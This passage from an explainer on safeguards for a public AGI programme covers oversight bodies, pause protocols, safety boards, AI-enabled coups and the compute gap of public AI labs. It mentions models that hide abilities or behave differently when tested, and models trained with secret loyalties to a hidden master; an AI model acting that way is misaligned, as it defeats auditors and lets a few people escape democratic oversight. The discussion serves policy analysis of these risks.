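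A separate regulator may become too cautious because it gets the blame for accidents but little credit for useful inventions. Many supporters of nuclear power think this happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 2024 Congress told it not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The commission's independence is now also in doubt. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and critics fear that the administration could use the *Slaughter* ruling against it (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

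### Checking work that is secret

Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had sole responsibility for nuclear bills and exclusive access to much of the related secret information. Its members learned a great deal about the subject, but they also became some of nuclear power's strongest supporters, and nobody else in Congress knew enough to challenge them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AGI programme could report to at least two committees with different concerns, such as defence and civil liberties, so that one group of supporters could not control all the information.

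Legislators who are given classified information often cannot act on it publicly. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it until Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. Agencies can also interfere with their overseers. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its officers had improperly searched the computer files of Senate staff investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners.

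Inspectors general work inside government departments and look for waste, fraud and danger. They can read internal records, demand documents from contractors and take complaints from staff. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate an AGI project run under a defence contract. The defence secretary would have to send the findings to Congress twice a year, and the public would see them within 60 days, with secret material removed. She doubts that an ordinary inspector general's office would have the technical skill, so she suggests a special inspector general for AGI. The government has created special inspectors general before, for example to track its spending on rebuilding Afghanistan.

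A president can weaken this system by dismissing the inspectors. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The defence secretary can also stop some investigations on national security grounds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, is safer from the president because it is part of Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed by Congress but not by the president. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove, so the GAO could reveal that a training run was dangerous but could not halt it. Intelligence agencies have also resisted GAO audits, so a law creating an AGI programme should explicitly give the GAO access to the programme's computers and staff.

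Independent groups such as METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, have already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and could do the same for a public programme. They would need a contract that the programme could not cancel after a bad result and, if the work were secret, security clearances.

Secrecy would still limit what the public could learn, but the details voters need are often of little use to a spy. Suppose a model failed 3 of 12 safety tests and the board approved it by four votes to one. The programme could publish the test results and the vote without revealing the model's weights, the training methods or the precise weaknesses. It could also publish its spending, the number of times staff had halted a training run and the number of complaints. Officials would be tempted to classify embarrassing numbers as well as dangerous ones, so somebody outside the programme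 should decide what stays secret.

### Staff who object

Technical staff will usually notice a problem first. Several American agencies have "dissent channels" that let employees challenge a decision without going to the press. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an AGI project use the kind of channel that tries to resolve complaints rather than the kind that only passes them on.

Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. A three-person panel reviews the complaint, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the complainant's chain of command. The complainant can appeal. In an AGI project, another person could present the case to keep the complainant anonymous, but anonymity would be difficult in a small team where only four people had seen the test results.

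Legal protection for whistle-blowers is patchy. The government office that handles their cases has called it "untested" whether the law covers people who use dissent channels. A contractor's employee can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but the danger from an unfinished AI model may be real but not specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would protect more mistaken warnings, which seems acceptable if staff take them to cleared investigators and do not publish secrets.

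Managers in a secret programme can punish people without dismissing them, by withdrawing their security clearances. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the atomic bomb and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He lost his influence over nuclear policy, and the government did not overturn the decision until 2022, long after his death. Courts rarely question the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. An AGI programme could let an outside panel review any withdrawal that followed a complaint.

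The *Slaughter* ruling may make it even harder to protect staff who object. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling could affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, although the Court did not decide this. If a president could dismiss them at will, a promise not to punish staff for objecting would depend on the president, who is also the person their objections would be most likely to embarrass.

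### Rules for how the models behave

A model trained to obey whoever runs the programme could help an official break the law with fewer human accomplices. A public programme could reduce this risk by publishing rules for what its models must refuse and whose instructions they follow when instructions conflict. Some private developers already publish such rules.

Outsiders can debate the model's rules once they are published, but they need access to the model to check whether it follows them. Auditors could read the training instructions, test the finished model and keep a digital fingerprint of its weights. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the auditors would know they had to test the model again.

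Officials could get around this with a secret annex for military use or by running a second model that auditors never saw. An annex may be unavoidable, since armies will not publish everything they do, but the cleared overseers should see it, along with a complete list of the chips and what each group is running. The model's behaviour could also mislead the auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

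The programme also needs limits on who can direct the models. It could require two people from different offices to approve any change to a model's rules, and log instructions in a record that neither person could erase. The president could be allowed to stop a model but not to retrain it privately. Two officials loyal to the president could still collude, so these limits work better if one of the offices reports to Congress. The danger that a leader could use AI to seize power also bears on the separate question of whether a single programme should exist at all.

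### Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a central project

The most detailed plan for safeguards in an American AGI project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who based it on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development and asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. Her study announces four priorities but sets out only three:

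- The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people.
- It should remain able to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that this is unsafe.
- Its leaders should plan from the start for what happens after they succeed, including how they will avoid provoking a war.

She then proposes seven safety features. Each has a weak point.

| Feature | Failure it should prevent | How it works | How it could fail |
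|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Leaders hear about a danger too late | Staff report regularly, when training grows past set amounts, and when a model shows certain abilities | A model hides its abilities during tests |
| Pause protocols | Work continues despite a warning | Any technical employee can halt a training run; a longer pause needs senior approval | Someone uses the power for sabotage, or managers punish those who use it |
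| Board oversight | The builders approve their own work | Technical experts must approve major training runs and risky uses | The president dismisses them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Safety measures look better than they are | One team examines the safety work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Nobody has a reliable way to make the estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Builders exaggerate a rival's progress to justify hurrying | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for crises | Leaders ignore unwelcome intelligence |
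| Verification project | Countries cannot agree to slow down because neither can check on the other | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance | The tools are not ready when countries need them |
| Automated research plan | AI speeds up research beyond what people can supervise | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work | Leaders relax the limits when a rival catches up |

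Her rules for pausing borrow from industries where junior staff often see problems first. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. In the AGI project, a member of the technical staff would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the run. That colleague would not talk to the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing, and the board would eventually decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with China.

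Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risks from those who decide which risks to take. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but advised against giving them to different staff, who might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes are high enough to justify separate teams, with weekly meetings to share information. Her proposed geopolitics division follows the same reasoning. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had taken too many risks because they had overestimated Germany's progress.

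The board is the most important part of the plan because it could forbid the project from continuing. Civilians would lead it, and Congress would give it binding authority over technical safety but not over military or diplomatic strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse models its appointments on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Each has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party.

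Choosing the experts would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who understand catastrophic risks, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about them. But people who study those risks full time are more likely to think them serious already, so a board made up only of such people might be well informed but unrepresentative of expert opinion.

The *Slaughter* ruling, which came nine months after her study appeared, creates a bigger problem because the president could now very probably dismiss any member of a board with binding powers. The Congressional Research Service identifies some tools that Congress still has, including requirements for minimum attendance and special majorities, but these could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

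The wording of the board's voting rule would matter. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and the president dismisses the two. If the law requires approval from two-thirds of the serving members, the remaining three can approve any training run. If it requires four votes, they can't approve any until the Senate confirms another member. A rule that allowed training to continue unless the board objected would be the weakest, because a president could prevent objections by leaving the board empty.

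A president might still order the project to ignore the board. Someone would then have to find out, have the legal right to sue, and persuade a court to act before the run finished.

The board could also have to withhold approval for a long time. Before each major step, the technical staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Nuclear regulators similarly require evidence that a reactor design is likely to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to delay AGI until researchers made several breakthroughs. A president who had funded the project to beat China would have a strong reason to replace the board.

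## Would one public programme concentrate power more than competing firms do?

A public AGI programme could compete with Anthropic and Google, much as public universities compete with private ones. But MAGIC would ban its competitors, and a centralised US project with a monopoly on compute would shut out competitors too. If a president then replaced the US project's safety board, nobody outside the project would have AI of similar power, and few people would understand it well enough to notice abuse.

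### Sacks and "Central Government AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, raised this danger in June 2026 when he attacked Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the AI firms' stock into a public fund. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders's bill would also give the public votes and seats on the firms' boards.

Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks expected nationalisation to speed up a fusion of companies and government that had already begun. He told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency to worry more about a central government AI. In his view, a government that owned AI could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and reserve benefits for people who behaved as it wanted.

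Sanders's bill would leave the firms with separate models and managers rather than create a central AI. But a fund with half the votes in every large AI firm could give them all the same instruction, so they would be much less independent than they looked. Sanders sees this power as an advantage, because the government could block decisions that might harm Americans. He and Sacks are describing the same veto, which would pass to whoever won the next election.

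One reply to Sacks is that firms already have the powers he fears. When Sacks wrote a similar post about the Pope's views on AI, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, asked whether unelected companies could not already censor, monitor and control citizens. Ackerman's case for nationalisation rests on the same fear about companies.

A state with a monopoly on advanced AI could also punish people through its police, courts and prisons. A firm has none of these, and its customers can usually go elsewhere. Marcus is right, though, that a chief executive answers to fewer people than a president does.

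Marcus also pointed out that the government had punished a company, presumably Anthropic, for refusing to help with surveillance. The case supports both sides. Anthropic could still refuse, although the Pentagon could hurt it. In a state laboratory, the same demand would have been an order to employees. Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* summarises an argument that much mass surveillance is already legal in the United States but has been too laborious to carry out. AI could do the watching at a rapidly falling cost, so AI developers' willingness to refuse would matter more.

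Having several competing firms is a good safeguard against concentrated power only if the government cannot direct them all. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, makes this point in a passage quoted by the R Street Institute. He fears both an outright state monopoly and a small group of firms that owe their position to the government.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why advanced AI might make it easier to seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government or stay in office illegally needs many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run ministries and engineers to keep communications working. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn a journalist.

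In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave some of the credit for that vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

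AI systems could do much of the helpers' work without their reluctance. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that one person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help its hidden master. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty.
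- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In a state programme, a president would already have lawful command of the armed forces. He could ask the laboratory for a military model without the usual refusals, classify the request, and install the model in drones and surveillance systems. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, but a drone would refuse one only if somebody had trained it to. If AI did most of the laboratory's research, perhaps a dozen people would need to know that the usual refusals had been left out.

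A chief executive has no army, so he or she would need an indirect way to seize power. For example, a firm could sell the armed forces a model with a secret loyalty and wait until they depended on it. But the government could inspect the model before buying it, rival firms could test it, and the police could arrest the executive. These obstacles would be weaker if the firm were far ahead of everyone else or the president were part of the plot.

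Employees can restrain or protect a firm's leaders. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and the board gave way. They had this influence because OpenAI could not replace them. Once AI can do their jobs, threatening to resign will have little effect in either a firm or a government laboratory.

A state monopoly therefore seems more dangerous than one firm among several, because the person at the top already controls much else. A private monopoly might be nearly as dangerous. Nobody has yet carried out a coup by replacing people with AI, and doing so fully would require AI much more capable than today's. Soldiers may also be harder to replace than programmers, since people still have to occupy buildings. But AI would not have to replace everyone, since Yoon's 2024 attempt to impose martial law in South Korea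 might have succeeded with a few hundred more obedient troops.

Safeguards such as audits and a rule that two people must approve any change to a model would make it harder to install a secret loyalty. They work as long as the leader still needs the people who enforce them.

### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good. It argues more firmly that nobody should be very confident that a merger would help.

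A merged project would have no domestic competitor to hurry it, though its own teams might compete with one another. Regulation could also restrain separate firms. Competition also gives firms reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and build products that customers trust. These incentives probably work best for faults that customers can see, such as a chatbot's rude answers, rather than hidden ones, such as a secret loyalty.

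A merger's effects on the race with China are less certain. Putting all its compute into one project might give the US a longer lead and more time to pause for safety work. If its lead grew from 12 months to 18, for example, the project could pause for six months and still be as far ahead as before. But bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could slow the project down, and China might merge its own projects more efficiently. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

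These delays would be a drawback for someone who mainly wants America to reach AGI first, but possibly a benefit for someone who mainly wants more time for safety research.

A single project would have fewer separate systems to secure and more money to secure them. But spies can also get in through staff and buildings, so a very large project might have more weak points than several small ones. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start sooner, before its defences were ready. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them. The US government could also protect several firms without merging them.

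Forethought thinks that merging competing AGI projects into one would concentrate power. A merger would remove the rivals that have the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can get more deeply involved in one project than in five.

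Good design could reduce these problems. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought trusts such rules less than competition, because a government can drop a rule, whereas a firm that stops selling its best products loses customers to its rivals. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

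Whether someone favours a merger depends mainly on how they weigh the danger of a dictator against the danger of an AI that nobody controls. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and notes that many others put it higher. A reader who thinks it is 50% could accept everything Forethought says about power and still favour a merger, if it slowed the race. Forethought also acknowledges that governments might fail to regulate competing firms, which would make having several projects more dangerous than it expects.

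### A calculation with five projects

Suppose five separate projects each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that the risks are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A single project would be safer than the five combined if its own risk were below 23%, so it could be four times as risky as each of them, at 20%, and still be slightly safer. This is a strong argument for merging, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

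| Assumption about the five projects | Risk from each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Their risks are independent | 5% | 22.6% |
| Competition makes each of them less careful | 8% | 34.1% |
| Rivals catch half of each other's disasters in time | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| Rivals catch four-fifths of them in time | 1% | 4.9% |
| A flaw they all share accounts for 3 points of the risk | 5% | 12.6% |
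| They all fail together or not at all | 5% | 5.0% |

In the row with a shared flaw, the flaw has a 3% chance of causing a disaster everywhere. Each project also has about a 2.1% chance of failing for its own reasons, which brings its total risk to 5%. In four of the six rows, a single project with a 10% risk would be safer than the five projects, and in the other two it would be more dangerous.

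Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. AI firms use similar chips and training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so their risks are probably linked. But firms that make the same mistakes are also likely to miss them in each other's work. It would therefore be wrong to count the full benefit of both linked risks and rivals' checks.

The calculation also treats all disasters as equally bad. If one of five firms tried to use its AI to seize power, the government and the other four firms would have similar systems to resist it with, but nobody would have such systems to resist a single national project. An AI that escaped human control and could not be stopped might be just as bad whichever project built it. So the calculation supports a merger most strongly for accidents that nobody can reverse, and least for abuses that rivals could stop.

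### Would a state programme provoke China?

Merging the US projects would still leave projects in other countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. They argue that a country racing to build AGI risks losing the race, starting a war, or building an AI that escapes human control.

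Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing yet. China has not shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and its public statements do not suggest it is rushing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The US has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

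China's public behaviour is only modest evidence, because a secret programme would be hard to see. Still, one historical case is a reason to take the warning seriously. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one. If America's leading AI researchers disappeared into a classified laboratory, Chinese officials could easily draw a similar conclusion.

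*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts a more hostile response. It criticises the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The three imagine a compound in the American desert, filled with chips the government has obtained under the Defense Production Act. Satellites could find the compound and missiles could reach it. Many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would make secrets hard to keep.

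China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it worked as planned. If the US kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate China. If it lost control, China could suffer along with everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. An attacker could move through several stages:

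1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks damage a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The US could build its data centres underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

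Sabotage has many precedents. Barnett and Scher mention Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant, and American cyber operations against North Korea. These precedents are imperfect because none of the targets could retaliate as strongly as the US or China could. The operations against North Korea also failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

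Barnett and Scher add that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if each side can monitor the other's work and damage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that if developers learned to block spies and hackers, their rivals could sabotage them only with missiles, and a small misjudgement could start a war. Better security, one of the main reasons for a state programme, could therefore make the standoff more dangerous.

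Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US or China would attack the other to stop its AI work. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and few governments would bomb a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could also turn a dispute over AI into a war between the US and China.

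Private ownership would not prevent covert sabotage, which seems much more likely than missile strikes. China would have almost the same reason to fear a superintelligence at OpenAI as one at a national laboratory. But a president who announced a national effort to reach AGI first would remove any doubt about American intentions, and an organisation that held all the AI chips would be an obvious target. A public laboratory that published its safety work and did not try to get ahead of anyone would give China much less reason to react. Whether a programme leads to a race seems to depend more on its stated purpose and secrecy than on who owns it.

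Some people defend racing on the grounds that a lead would allow caution later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the US slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a strong position. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would wait quietly and the US would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

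Fear of defeat could make a government less careful than a firm. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that officials might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said any risk above three in a million was too high.

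Rendall and colleagues argue that countries should share methods for making AI safe, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Similarly, the US shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A public laboratory could publish such methods without worrying about lost sales, unless its government classified them.

### Keeping several centres of power

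Forethought disagrees with people who think that AGI development will end up in one project anyway, so the government might as well design a good one early. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but the market could still support more than one. If AGI cost $100 billion to train and brought in $250 billion, two firms that split the revenue could each cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government that wants AI for defence can work with several contractors.

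A bigger danger is that one developer uses AI to speed up its own research and leaves the others far behind. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much compute, adjusted for improvements in method. This would limit the leader's advantage, but every sale of weights would create another copy that could be stolen.

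Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A central project could be limited to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could remain independent but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. That body would still be powerful, since a president who controlled it could favour loyal firms, but it would not have all the AI.

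A public laboratory that competed with private ones could also help detect abuse. Its researchers could look for secret loyalties in the firms' models before the government used them, and the firms' researchers could examine the government's models. That second check would require the government to show its military models to outsiders, which it would be very reluctant to do.

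## How close have public AI programmes come to the leading firms?

A public laboratory could check the leading firms' models, or compete with them, only if its own models were nearly as good. No public programme has such models today. A state institute in Abu Dhabi came closest in September 2023, when it released a model slightly better than the one behind the first version of ChatGPT. Its model was clearly worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and the leading firms have since pulled further ahead.

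Most public programmes never set out to build AGI, so their distance from the frontier is only partly a sign of failure.

| Programme | Money | Compute | People | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates, 2023) | Abu Dhabi's government | About 7 million chip-hours, rented from Amazon | 14 authors on the main paper | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 20 million Swiss francs in grants for 2025–28, plus a public supercomputer | Up to 4,096 chips for about three months | Over 800 researchers in the wider initiative | At least 14 months behind the best open-weight models |
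| OpenEuroLLM (EU, 2025–28) | €37.4 million | Time on shared EU supercomputers | 20 universities, firms and computing centres | 38 small single-language models in 2025 |
| Genesis Mission (US, from 2025) | Over $600 million in early awards and calls for proposals | National laboratories' machines, with 110,000 more Nvidia chips planned | About 40,000 staff at 17 laboratories | Relies on private firms' frontier models |
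| AI gigafactories (EU, from 2026) | €30 billion, mostly still to be raised | About 100,000 chips at each site | Companies are bidding to build them | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| EFAI (seven EU states, from 2027) | Over €1 billion | 100 million chip-hours a year planned | Advisory committee in place | Launched in December 2026 |

### The Gulf's state-funded models

The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute built Falcon 180B, which was probably the best open-weight model for a few months. Anyone could download the weights, but companies needed the institute's permission to sell the model as an online service.

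The institute then turned to smaller models that could run on cheap hardware. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters (weights), compared with 180 billion in the 2023 model.

In September 2025 MBZUAI, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think with the Emirati company G42 and compared it with much bigger models. K2 Think was a further-trained version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that some of the test problems overlapped with its training data and that the comparisons with rivals were unfair. That December MBZUAI released K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch. Its makers reported that it beat another version of Qwen2.5, which was by then 15 months old.

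Abu Dhabi could have afforded a much bigger attempt, since its state funds manage well over $1 trillion, but it has put more effort into data centres and shares in American AI firms. G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain offers an Arabic model, ALLaM, but it has also spent far more on data centres. Both countries will host a great deal of compute, but American firms will control the weights of the best models that run on it.

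### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, so other researchers can check how they made it. They removed web pages from the training data if the site's owner had asked AI developers not to collect them, even if the request came after the pages were collected. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of it was not in English.

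The larger Apertus model did about as well as Llama 3.1 on general tests of language understanding, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. Meta had released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, 14 months before Apertus came out. OpenAI had released GPT-5 one month before Apertus, so anyone who wanted the most capable assistant had little reason to choose Apertus.

But some of this weakness resulted from features that the universities wanted. A firm that ignored website owners' requests and concentrated on English and computer code would probably have got higher scores from the same chips. Apertus showed that a model can be trained lawfully and transparently, but it is much weaker evidence that a small country could build AGI.

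### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists AI systems, data and automated laboratories. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem. The department later listed 26 problems in fields such as fusion and nuclear power.

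The mission does not aim to build a government AGI, although politicians have compared it to the Manhattan Project. It depends on the firms that a public AGI programme would have to match. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind gave all 17 national laboratories access to its AI system for generating scientific hypotheses.

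Firms also supply much of the hardware. Nvidia and Oracle agreed in October 2025 to build two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, one with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the other with 100,000. Under a similar $1 billion partnership at Oak Ridge, the department hosts the machines, AMD and its partners provide much of the capital, and the two sides share the computing time.

This gets scientists good models quickly and spares taxpayers the cost of training them. But the government can lose access when it quarrels with a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

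### The growing compute gap

A common rule of thumb estimates how much arithmetic it takes to train a model. Multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

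Elon Musk's firm xAI released Grok 4 two months before Apertus. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times as many as Apertus took. The next table makes the same comparison for other models, including BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers created on a French public supercomputer.

| Public model | Released | Operations | Large private model of the time | Operations | Ratio |
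|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the largest private training runs grew more than twentyfold, while the largest published runs by public programmes hardly grew. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could be wrong by a factor of about two, but an error of that size would not change the pattern. The table could be missing a secret government model, although the compute it would need makes that unlikely.

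### OpenEuroLLM and the gigafactories

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 partners, led by Charles University in Prague. It is developing open models for the EU's 24 official languages and several others. The EU pays €20.6 million of the budget, and the partners apply separately for time on public supercomputers. Its first results included 38 models of about 2 billion parameters each, which it produced with another European project. These models are useful for comparing training data in different languages but are much smaller than frontier models.

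Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted at the launch that such a large consortium could be as focused as a small private firm. The Falcon team's record supports her point. The team was much smaller than most European consortia and came much closer to the frontier, although it also had more compute for its time than they do.

The EU's planned gigafactories are a bigger investment. Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, shared by companies and researchers. The European Commission announced the idea in February 2025, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that bidding opened on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months later.

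Europe's AI gigafactory programme has a headline budget of €30 billion for up to seven sites. Only about €1 billion of that was committed when bidding opened, and the chips will still be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* puts the available public funding at almost €10 billion. Both figures could be right if governments have set aside money but not yet promised it to particular sites. Either way, private investors would have to pay for most of the programme, and they will expect a return.

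If all seven sites opened with 100,000 chips each, they would have 700,000 chips in total. A modern AI chip and its share of the server use roughly 1.3 to 2 kilowatts, so together they would draw about 900 to 1,400 megawatts. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle can already supply about 1,037 megawatts to its hardware. The whole European programme would be about the size of one existing American site, and many users would have to share it.

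### EFAI

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the first European public programme that plans to run a large AI laboratory of its own. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs too much computing and engineering for universities.

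Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. AMD is an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The founders expect more than €1 billion in total to start the laboratory, so companies would provide most of the opening cash. The governments' main contribution would be time on public supercomputers, which they plan to provide at a rate of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. (A GPU is the kind of chip that developers use to train AI, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.)

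If renting similar chips cost $2.50 an hour, the computing time would be worth $250 million a year, somewhat more than the companies' €160 million. Most of EFAI's support, by value, would then be public, even though most of its cash came from companies. But the governments' contribution is less certain, as each state's exact commitment has not yet been set, according to Paperjam's *IA*, from Luxembourg.

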